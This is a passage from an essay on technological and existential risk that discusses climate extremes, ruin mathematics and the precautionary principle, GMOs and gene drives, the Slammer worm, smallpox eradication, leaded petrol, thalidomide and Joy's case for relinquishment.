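Carbon dioxide is a more difficult case, partly because fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. People who think climate change could be existential are mostly thinking of warming well beyond the usual forecasts. The IPCC estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that this range is narrower than earlier estimates and makes the worst outcomes less likely, but does not exclude them. For example, thawing permafrost could release methane, and some changes might sustain themselves once they had begun.

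The most alarming possibility he mentions comes from a 2019 model of the low clouds that cover large areas of ocean and reflect sunlight. In the model, these clouds broke up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and their loss added 8 °C of warming. The level before industrialisation was 280, so carbon dioxide would have doubled about 2.2 times. That increase alone would cause roughly 5.5 to 9 °C of warming, and the loss of the clouds would bring the total to between 13 and 17 °C.

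Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that with 11 or 12 °C of warming, most of the places where people now live would at times be so hot and humid that even a healthy person resting in the shade could die.

Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that outcomes as bad as global catastrophe or extinction remain "dangerously unexplored" (quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh). They also argued that warming could make other threats worse, but they did not put a probability on extinction. A 2025 report by British actuaries and climate scientists warned that 3 °C of warming by 2050 could mean more than 4 billion deaths.

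#### The case that it very probably is not

The cloud scenario is a long way off. The air now contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the level rises by 2.5 to 3 a year. At that rate it would take around 300 years to reach the scenario's 1,300. The level could rise faster if emissions grow or if forests and oceans absorb less of them, but people would still have generations to change course. The scientists who built the model also say it is very uncertain.

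The actuaries' warning depends on the planet warming more in the next 25 years than it has in the past 150. It is now about 1.4 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Even 4 billion deaths would leave about half of humanity alive.

A much hotter Earth would still have cooler places, such as high mountains and land near the poles, and people would have decades to move there. The migration would be terrible, with wars and famines, but it is hard to see how no one would survive.

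ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. John Halstead, whose research MacAskill drew on, struggled to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against experience, but the reasons for them seem better than the reasons for expecting extinction. Few people have studied the worst cases, which is a good reason to study them but not evidence that they are likely.

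This reassurance is weakest on indirect effects. If failed harvests set two nuclear powers against each other, warming might contribute to a war that killed far more people than the heat. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how much less likely such a war would be in a cooler world, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Climate change is clearly a global catastrophic risk, but whatever existential risk it carries is probably small and comes mostly from indirect effects like this.

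Another accumulating harm comes from chemicals that interfere with hormones, which some researchers have linked to falling fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it premature to treat these chemicals as an extinction threat but wants more research. A pollutant that reduced fertility everywhere would be harder to escape than heat, because survivors could not avoid it by moving north.

### What this means for hammers

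In 1973, a spray can would have fit the hammer analogy as well as a hammer did. It was a familiar product in millions of homes, and its contents were less dangerous to breathe than those of an old refrigerator. Yet CFCs from spray cans were building up in the atmosphere. A long record of safe use can show that a product does little harm to people near it, but not what happens to the substances it releases.

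Making the steel in hammers releases carbon dioxide. A billion hammers with half a kilogram of steel in each contain 500,000 tonnes of steel, and at about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, making it released a million tonnes of the gas. By the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, all the hammers in the world have warmed the planet by less than a millionth of a degree. Hammers pass this test easily, but the calculation is still necessary because the result for refrigerators would have been very different.

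## Irreversibility of harm, of release and of knowledge

When people call a technology irreversible, they may mean that nobody can repair the harm it does, that nobody can recall it after its release, or that nobody can unlearn how to make it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, nobody could recall CFCs once they were released, but much of the harm they did to the ozone layer was reversible.

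Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nothing can reverse their deaths. But vaccination campaigns did reverse the virus's spread, with great effort, and eliminated it from nature, where the last infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. Scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s, and nobody can withdraw that information. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus that had probably died out in nature, using DNA ordered from a company at a cost of about $100,000.

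| Example | Can anyone repair the harm? | Can anyone recall what got out? | Can people unlearn how to make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A killing with a hammer | No | Yes, the police can take the hammer | No |
| A world recession | Mostly, within years | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Thinning of the ozone layer | Mostly, over decades | No | No |
| Smallpox | Not for those who died | Yes, but it took years | No |

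An existential risk must threaten harm that is permanent and affects nearly everyone. A killing with a hammer is permanent, but it affects only the victim and those close to them. A recession can affect nearly everyone but usually ends, as when the world economy shrank in 2009 and grew again in 2010.

The permanence of knowledge does little to separate dangerous technologies from harmless ones, since people won't forget how to make hammers either. It is a problem only when the knowledge is of how to do great harm. In that case, governments can destroy the weapons without removing the danger. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, but it could presumably build them again.

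Knowledge can be lost, though. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing an old nuclear warhead found that nobody still knew how to make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. The factory had closed, few records remained and most of the staff had left. The engineers needed several years and tens of millions of dollars to make it again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had noticed. Written instructions leave out much of what skilled people know. But anyone who knows that something once worked has a good reason to keep trying, and copying a digital file, such as the published weights of an AI model, takes no skill.

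### Why ruin defeats trial and error

People usually make a technology safer by studying its failures. In 1954 two Comets, an early type of jet airliner, broke up in flight, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators pumped water in and out of another Comet's cabin until the metal cracked, and so learned that repeated pressure changes had weakened it. Manufacturers have since designed aircraft to withstand these changes.

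The crashes were ruin for the people on board, a loss with no chance to recover or try again. Engineers and passengers who were not on board lived to benefit from the lesson, but human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Ruin also makes averages misleading, because a series of bets can be a terrible plan even when each bet is favourable by itself. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin, with heads tripling her stake and tails losing it. If she bets everything she has on each of ten tosses, her average result is 1.5^10, or about 58 times what she started with. But a single tails leaves her with nothing to bet, so she has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of losing everything.

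Small risks of ruin add up in a similar way. Call the chance of ruin at each exposure p. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude in their paper on the precautionary principle that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". Read, who co-wrote that paper, and Burnham defend it in *Risky Business*, where they call ruin "a statistical certainty if the action that is ruinous is continued".

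### What the formula takes for granted

Ruin becomes certain only if people repeat the exposure without end. Ten exposures, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, carry a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, which may still be too high.

For repeated exposure to make ruin almost certain, the risk must also not fall too quickly. If people halve the risk with each exposure, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 and so on, all the later risks add up to no more than the first. The chance of ruin is then only about 1 in 5,000, however many times they are exposed. To lower the risk this way, they would have to learn from tests, theory or near misses, because they could not learn from ruin itself.

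If exposures are independent and each leaves some chance of survival, ruin is certain in the long run only if the separate risks add up to infinity. Even then, ruin can remain unlikely over any realistic number of exposures. For example, if the risk is 1 in 10,000 at the first exposure, 1 in 20,000 at the second, 1 in 30,000 at the third and so on, the sum is infinite, but it would take about 10^3,010 exposures for the chance of ruin to reach one half.

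The formula also treats the risk from each exposure as independent, whereas people are often unsure about a fixed fact, such as whether a technology is dangerous at all. Suppose there is an even chance that a new technology is completely safe, and otherwise each exposure carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of ruin. The average risk at the first exposure is 1 in 10,000, as before. But the total chance of ruin cannot exceed 50 per cent, and after 10,000 exposures it is 43 per cent instead of 63 per cent. Each safe exposure also makes it a little more likely that the technology is harmless.

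Taleb and colleagues accept this kind of evidence only from a very large sample. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, one can be 95 per cent confident after n independent exposures without a disaster that the risk per exposure is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 30,000 safe exposures to show that a risk is below 1 in 10,000. Even that many would not be enough for extinction, because nobody would be left to record an exposure that caused it.

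### Does ruin have an infinite cost?

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is fairly mild, since governments still have to consider costs. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Read and Burnham object that full certainty never exists, so this version would seem to apply to everything.

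Taleb and colleagues reserve their version for extreme cases, but it is much stricter, because it holds that no benefit can justify an action that might ruin a whole system. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the total is infinite, and it remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. The benefits of a technology are finite, so they can never outweigh that harm.

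The neurologist Steven Novella thinks this is too absolute. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), he imagines an experiment that might produce cheap, clean fusion power but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. He would run the experiment. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.008, and clean power would surely save more lives than that.

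The answer is less obvious if future people count. Bostrom has elsewhere given 10^16 as a cautious estimate of the number of people who could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. The benefits of cheap fusion might outweigh even that loss, but nobody can make the comparison if the loss is infinite.

Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to rank dangers by expected harm. A one-in-two chance of ruin and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same infinite expected harm, and so does doing nothing, if there is any chance that it leads to extinction. If we instead always chose whatever makes ruin least likely, the smallest reduction in that risk would outweigh any number of lives lost in other ways.

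Losing all life on Earth would probably not be an infinite loss. Taleb and colleagues don't treat a road death as an infinite loss, because the person would have died anyway. Life on Earth would also end anyway, because the sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Losing all that time would be an enormous but finite loss.

They accept that some risks are zero for practical purposes. They say nobody needs to worry that scratching a nose will end the world, because nature has survived trillions of disturbances that small. This makes their principle usable, but somebody then has to decide which risks count as zero, and that depends on evidence about each technology. Treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

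#### When doing nothing is also dangerous

In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester uses an argument from the physicist David Deutsch. Precaution relies on the assumption that existing knowledge is enough to keep people safe, but that knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation. Forrester's example is the Black Death, which killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population. People who understood how to alter genes might be able to stop the next such plague.

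The formula for ruin can also support his side. Suppose some natural danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity each year. A new technology would halve this risk, but its first use carries a one-time 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin. Over a century, the total chance of ruin is about 1 per cent without the technology and 0.6 per cent with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would use it, provided the figures were reliable.

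Taleb and colleagues would distrust the figures. They warn that measures meant to prevent harm often have unforeseen effects, and they would rather remove the cause of a danger than add something new. This is good advice when people created the danger, as they did with CFCs, but it doesn't help against an asteroid, which someone would have to deflect. NASA tested one way to do this in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

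### The value of waiting

Taleb and colleagues accuse critics, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, of confusing local harm with global ruin, citing his 2003 paper. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein considers irreversible and catastrophic harms separately. He rejects the strongest forms of the precautionary principle because action and inaction both carry risks, so these forms would forbid both. But he thinks people should often pay extra to keep their options open while they learn more. He also argues that money cannot make up for some losses, such as the extinction of a species.

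Sunstein also points out that almost any loss is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so the size of the loss has to matter too. Precautions can also be irreversible, because nobody can get back the money spent on a power station or the lives that a delayed medicine would have saved.

In a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why keeping options open is valuable. They showed that if people expect to learn more later, a simple comparison of average costs and benefits makes an irreversible decision look better than it is.

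Their reasoning also applies to the release of a modified insect. Suppose the insect, if harmless, would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a one-in-four chance that it is harmful, in which case it would bring the same 10 in the first period but do damage worth 50 in the second. Tests during the first period would show whether it is harmful.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
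|---|---|---|---|
| Never release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release it now | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Test it first, then decide | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Release it now, with a way to recall it | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |

Someone who considered only the first two rows would release the insect. Testing first is better because it keeps the three-in-four chance of a benefit and avoids the damage. The last row assumes that people would discover the problem and recall the insect before the second period. In that case, the ability to recall it is worth 12.5, which is more than the insect itself is worth.

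Waiting isn't always best. If the first period's benefit were 15, releasing the insect at once would be worth 10, more than testing it first. Waiting is also useful only if people learn something in the meantime. If the tests gave no information, waiting would be worth nothing, because release in the second period would lose 5 on average and nobody would choose it. And if the damage were infinite, the tests would have to rule it out completely to justify release, which no real test can do.

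### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply their strict rule to genetically modified crops but not to small-scale nuclear energy. They accept that a reactor accident can do great harm, but argue that scientists have studied radiation extensively and that the harm stays fairly local. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is therefore enough, in their view, unless the world builds so many reactors that the danger is no longer local. They disclose that an American nuclear industry body paid Taleb for lecturing on risk in 2011.

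Genetically modified crops are alive, so their pollen can fertilise wild relatives, and then nobody can separate the new genes from the old. By 2014 almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soya beans were genetically modified, so a hidden fault could affect much of the food supply at once. Taleb and colleagues argue that traditional breeding is safer because changes spread slowly and bad varieties die out locally. Engineers can put a fish gene into a tomato without this gradual local testing.

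They call the risk of famine without genetically modified crops a "red herring" because they think hunger comes mainly from bad economic and farming policies. They calculate that the maize the United States turned into ethanol could have fed two-thirds of a billion people.

Novella considers the mathematics rigorous but the biology naive. He writes that invasive species are far riskier than modified crops, and that ecosystems do not collapse even when such species invade, because they settle into a new balance. He compares introducing a modified crop to falling one foot, and argues that a hundred such falls do not add up to one fall from a hundred feet. He also objects that Taleb's group ignores the risks of the alternatives, since growing enough food without modified crops may take more land or pesticide.

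Taleb and colleagues reply to such critics that a probability expert needn't be a carpenter to understand roulette. But the expert can calculate the odds only because he knows what is on the wheel, and judging whether a modified crop could cause ruin requires knowledge of plants. Taleb and colleagues show that the new genes can spread, but not that any harm would spread with them or that it would be ruinous.

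Their worry about planting the same crop everywhere is better founded, though it applies to conventional crops too. In 1970 most American maize shared a trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but also made the plants vulnerable to a fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of the country's crop. Seed companies went back to other varieties, and harvests soon recovered.

#### The record since 2014

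Farmers now grow genetically modified crops on roughly 200 million hectares. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no good evidence that the existing ones were riskier to eat than conventional crops, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. But it found that weeds resistant to the herbicides used with these crops had become a serious problem for farmers. Some insects have also evolved resistance to crops that produce their own insecticide.

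At least one modified plant has proved impossible to recall. In 2003, wind carried seed and pollen of a herbicide-resistant lawn grass from trial fields in Oregon, and the company that developed it has never managed to eradicate it. The grass grows in irrigation ditches and can clog them, but so far it has been only a nuisance.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one exposure. If an exposure is a year of planting worldwide, the 30 years since farmers began growing these crops widely show only that the annual chance of ruin is below about 1 in 10, by the rule of three. If an exposure is one farm in one season, there have been hundreds of millions, and the same rule gives a tiny upper limit on the chance of ruin per exposure. But the rule assumes that exposures are independent, and farms that sow the same seed are not, so the second limit is unreliable.

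The record is therefore too short to rule out a rare disaster, so the case for the crops also has to rest on biology. Nobody has described a plausible way for modified maize to cause human extinction, and maize barely survives without farmers. A suspicion this vague doesn't seem to justify a rule that no benefit can override.

Courts have sometimes been more receptive to the precautionary principle. Read and Burnham welcomed a decision in which the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on it to rule against field trials of a genetically modified, insect-resistant aubergine. The court reversed its decision in 2016 because the trials had already finished. In 2024 another Philippine court halted commercial growing of the aubergine and of golden rice, which supplies a precursor of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children, so if golden rice would have helped them, the delay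 also does irreversible harm.

### Gene drives

Gene drives fit the argument for strict precaution better than crops do, because their designers intend them to spread through wild populations. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. With a gene drive, more than 90 per cent of the offspring inherit the chosen trait, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

Most gene drive designs use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA. The drive sits on one chromosome of a pair and cuts the other at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal has two copies to pass on. This is self-replication, with an R above 1 while the drive is rare.

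Suppose an animal that inherits one copy of the drive passes it to 95 per cent of its offspring. If q is the share of all copies of the gene that carry the drive, the share in the next generation is

q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.95

The first term comes from animals that inherited two copies of the drive, and the second from those that inherited one. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the drive makes up more than half of all copies of the gene after 11 generations and 97 per cent after 13. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that animals mate at random and that the drive does them no harm. In practice, cells sometimes repair the cut without copying the drive, which can leave a gene that the drive can no longer cut.

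Mosquitoes can go through 11 generations in about a year, while humans would take nearly 300 years. A gene drive in people would therefore be an extremely slow weapon, and doctors would have generations to notice it. Any danger to humanity would have to come through other species, such as those people depend on for food.

Researchers mainly want to use gene drives against malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Some drives would shrink the mosquito population. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that one such drive had wiped out caged populations within 12 generations. Other drives would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to pass on the disease. The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026) reports that scientists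 at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute presented such a mosquito in June 2026.

Nobody could simply recall a standard gene drive after its release. Scientists might release a second drive to overwrite the first, but then the second would be in the wild instead. The harm it would cause is harder to predict. Losing a mosquito species would be permanent, and the drive might reach close relatives through interbreeding. But ecologists know of no animal that depends entirely on the main malaria mosquitoes, and most places have other mosquito species. A bad outcome would probably be regional and endurable.

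#### Self-limiting versions

Some gene drives are designed to stop by themselves. In a daisy-chain drive, the parts sit at separate places in the genome. Part C makes part B spread and part B makes part A spread, but nothing makes C spread. If C harms the animals that carry it, it gradually disappears. B then loses its advantage, and finally A does too. Other drives spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, such as half, so a few stray insects cannot establish them elsewhere. People could also reverse such a drive by releasing enough ordinary insects.

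Modified insects can also work without a gene drive. Uganda's Virus Research Institute is studying mosquitoes that produce mostly male offspring, and males do not transmit malaria. Third World Network, a research and campaigning group critical of the technology, notes that a United Nations expert group assessed self-limiting insects and gene drives separately. Separating them is sensible because they differ in whether people can end a release.

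A release that ends by itself comes close to the last row of the table above, where people can try something and still change their minds. But they have to release many more insects and keep doing so, which would be expensive across a continent. Self-limiting designs also don't stop the knowledge from spreading, since a laboratory that can build a daisy-chain drive has most of the skills it would need to build a standard one.

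#### Policy in 2026

Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News. Target Malaria, an international research project, hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. But Burkina Faso suspended the project's work there in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because reducing the number of mosquitoes might affect the environment unpredictably.

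Most international rules leave decisions about gene drives to individual countries. In 2018 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, called for a precautionary approach and case-by-case assessment. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), which favours the technology, describes the 2018 decision as "cautious but supportive". Governments have also welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives under the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety agreement linked to the Convention.

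Governments were still arguing about precaution in 2026. A draft text of the Convention on Biological Diversity had brackets, the usual sign of disagreement, around a phrase calling for a precautionary approach to releases. Governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risks of modified organisms at a conference in Armenia that ended on 31 October, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

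Both sides cite the same report by a United Nations expert group. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) uses it to argue that synthetic biology has "vast, cross-cutting benefits", but accepts that gene drives against invasive species are mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Third World Network says the report shows that current benefits to biodiversity are "sorely lacking" and that assessment needs to be more precautionary. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about potential benefits and the second is mostly about benefits so far.

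By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, delaying any release is worthwhile if researchers use the time to learn how a gene drive behaves and whether they can stop it. A moratorium that also ended laboratory research would be much harder to defend, because it would prevent that learning while malaria went on killing hundreds of thousands of people a year. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and own the data. He also asks who would be liable if a release did harm, and whether anyone could stop it.

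## When a harm or a technology cannot be stopped

Adetifa asked whether anyone could stop a gene drive release that did harm, which is a question about a harm already under way. People may also want to withdraw a product already in use, or halt a technology's development before any product exists. Those who call something unstoppable often have a good argument about one of these tasks but apply it to another. For instance, even if no government can halt research on viruses everywhere, it doesn't follow that nobody can stop an epidemic.

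Hammers are unstoppable in two of these senses, because no government could collect them all and their development finished long ago. This does not make them dangerous, since bystanders or the police can usually restrain an attacker, who would otherwise tire or run away. By contrast, governments could withdraw products containing CFCs but could not stop the damage to the ozone layer that was already under way.

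### How fast a harm grows and how fast people respond

If the police take twenty minutes instead of ten to reach a man with a hammer, he has about twice as long to hurt people. Delay does far more damage when a harm copies itself, because something that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days.

| Doubling time | Growth after 30 days | Growth after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 1,000-fold | About a million-fold |
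| 10 days | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 30 days | 2-fold | 4-fold |

The first row is realistic, at least for a while. In March 2020, recorded COVID-19 cases were doubling about every three days in several European countries.

Suppose health workers can isolate 100 infected people a day before they infect anyone else. An outbreak that doubles every three days adds new cases at a rate of about 23 per cent of its size per day (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3), so the workers can keep up only while there are fewer than about 430 cases. An unchecked outbreak that starts from one case passes that size after 26 days. If the workers could isolate 1,000 people a day, they would have until day 36, only ten days longer. Slowing the spread helps more. If cases doubled every six days, 100 isolations a day would be enough until day 59.

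Whether a harm is unstoppable therefore depends on when people notice it and what they have ready, as well as on the harm itself.

### The Slammer worm

On 25 January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team counted about 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

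Slammer spread quickly because the whole program was only 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each machine to reply, and the number of machines it had infected doubled every 37 minutes.

When the Slammer worm spread, roughly one in 57,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion or so possible addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine. Early on, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, so it found a new vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds. The number of infected machines should therefore have doubled about every 10 seconds (14 × 0.69), which is close to the measured figure. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were sharing the same overloaded connections.

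Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The operators were also lucky that Slammer used a channel few important services needed. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm did.

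The Slammer worm disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre in Washington state. It did so only by clogging networks, because it contained no instructions to damage the machines. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and installing Microsoft's patch kept it from coming back. Most of the harm was therefore easy to repair, though Moore and colleagues warn that a worm written to do damage would probably have been much worse.

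In 2002, months before the Slammer worm spread, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited. Nobody could stop Slammer once it had started, but the owners of the infected machines could have prevented nearly all of it by installing the patch. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could respond in time to worms this fast.

### How vaccination beat smallpox

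Smallpox was far deadlier than the Slammer worm but spread far more slowly. It killed about three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught its severe form. *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) reports that people fell ill about 12 days after infection and mostly infected others three to five days after their fever began. Each round of infection therefore took a little over two weeks.

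In the West African outbreaks that J. Michael Lane describes, an infected person rarely passed the disease to as many as three others, most of them in the same household. Even with three new infections per case, cases would have doubled only about every ten days. Slammer doubled roughly 100,000 times as fast.

In a population with no immunity, R would have been higher. Most estimates Nishiura and colleagues review are between 3.5 and 7. Researchers have estimated R at both 1.1 and 6.9 for a 1967 outbreak in the Nigerian town of Abakaliki, mainly because the model that gave 1.1 did not account for the immunity people already had. If R is 6, mass vaccination alone has to protect more than 83 per cent of the population (1 − 1/6) to bring it below 1. That was hard in poor countries where many people lived far from a clinic.

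#### Vaccinating around each case

In 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough smallpox vaccine for everyone, so he and his colleagues looked for people with the disease and vaccinated those around them. In this approach, which became known as surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination, health workers isolated each patient and vaccinated the patient's household and other close contacts, then the people close to those contacts. If a contact fell ill anyway, the next people in the chain were already immune.

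It worked partly because smallpox gave people time to act. Nishiura and colleagues estimate that less than a quarter of infections happened before the rash appeared. If a patient would otherwise infect six people, perfect isolation from the start of the rash reduces that to about 1.4. This is still above 1, so stopping the spread also requires vaccination.

The smallpox vaccine can probably protect people after exposure. In an outbreak in Leicester, England, in 1903 and 1904, doctors vaccinated 210 people on the first day after exposure, and none of them became ill. Of the 116 people vaccinated on the fourth day or later, 10 became ill. But there was no comparable group of unvaccinated people, so nobody can say how many the vaccine protected.

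Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, used a computer model to combine these effects. They assumed that an outbreak began with one patient in a population with no immunity, and that doctors usually recognised later cases quickly.

| Measures | R | People who fall ill, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.23 | Keeps growing |
| Isolate patients after diagnosis | 1.65 | Keeps growing |
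| Also vaccinate their contacts | 0.67 | 15 |
| Also monitor those contacts | 0.53 | 6 |

With vaccination but no monitoring, the number of people who fell ill ranged from 1 to 123 across runs of the model, and one outbreak lasted 334 days. The chances of containing the outbreak fell sharply if doctors took more than a day longer to recognise cases and nobody monitored the contacts.

The real campaign went faster than its planners expected. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that it covered 20 countries, which had their last cases in May 1970. In a commentary, *Smallpox eradication in west and central Africa revisited* (1998), Foege writes that the success in Nigeria led other countries to adopt the strategy.

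Some people thought ring vaccination was so effective that mass vaccination should end, but many countries had eliminated smallpox before the global campaign began in 1967 (Healio, 2013). The African campaign also used both methods. Nishiura and colleagues conclude that ring vaccination worked well alongside isolation, but that its effect is hard to separate from that of earlier vaccination.

#### Why it took so long

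Edward Jenner created the smallpox vaccine in 1796, according to WHO's *Smallpox*, so everyone the disease killed in the twentieth century died after people had the means to prevent it. Early vaccine spoiled in the heat, and a heat-stable, freeze-dried version became widely available only in the 1950s. Money and organisation were also lacking. For most of that time, smallpox could be stopped in some countries but not in others, although the virus was much the same.

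The eradication of smallpox doesn't show that people can stop every deadly replicator, because smallpox was an unusually easy target in some ways. The rash made cases obvious, survivors were normally immune for life, and the virus had no animal host. COVID-19 lacked all of these weaknesses. Many people passed it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any, so health workers who waited for symptoms often acted too late. Scientists developed vaccines within a year that saved many millions of lives, but the virus still circulates.

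### Withdrawing a product that people depend on

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. But a US government committee examined drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. Strong evidence that small amounts of lead harm children's brains came only in the 1970s. By then oil companies had built refineries around the additive,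 and many engines needed it. The United States finished removing it from petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

The doctors' warnings make this a weaker example of Collingridge's dilemma than it first seems. The doctors had foreseen roughly the right harm, but the government let sales continue because they had no proof. Some of what looks like ignorance in the dilemma may be a decision about who has to prove harm or safety.

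The sedative thalidomide is a counterexample to at least the second half of the dilemma. A West German company began selling it in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company that the drug appeared to cause severe birth defects, and the company took it off the West German market within two weeks. Some countries were slower, and the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies in all. But it could be withdrawn because nobody had built factories, roads or engines that needed it, and patients could take something else.

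Whether a product can be withdrawn depends less on how long it has been on sale than on how much else relies on it. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that would stay easy to change, rather than rely on forecasting their effects.

Withdrawing thalidomide did not repair the harm to the children or permanently end the drug's use. Doctors now prescribe it, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and a type of blood cancer.

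### The dispute over halting development

Joy thought people would have to act on some technologies before there was anything to withdraw. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He reached this proposal by ruling out the alternatives. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and those who went might take their problems with them. Defences might be as dangerous as the attack, since a shield of nanomachines like the one Drexler had proposed might damage the living world it was meant to protect.

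Joy's main evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy attributed the American decision to the fear that, although the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, other governments and terrorists could then copy them easily. He also worried that newer technologies would be easy to copy.

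The biological weapons treaty is a worse model than Joy suggested. It still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which worked on smallpox among other diseases. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay, that the programme existed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses inspectors to check that its members comply. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, but United Nations investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. A ban with inspectors can eliminate most stocks of a weapon without stopping every government determined to cheat.

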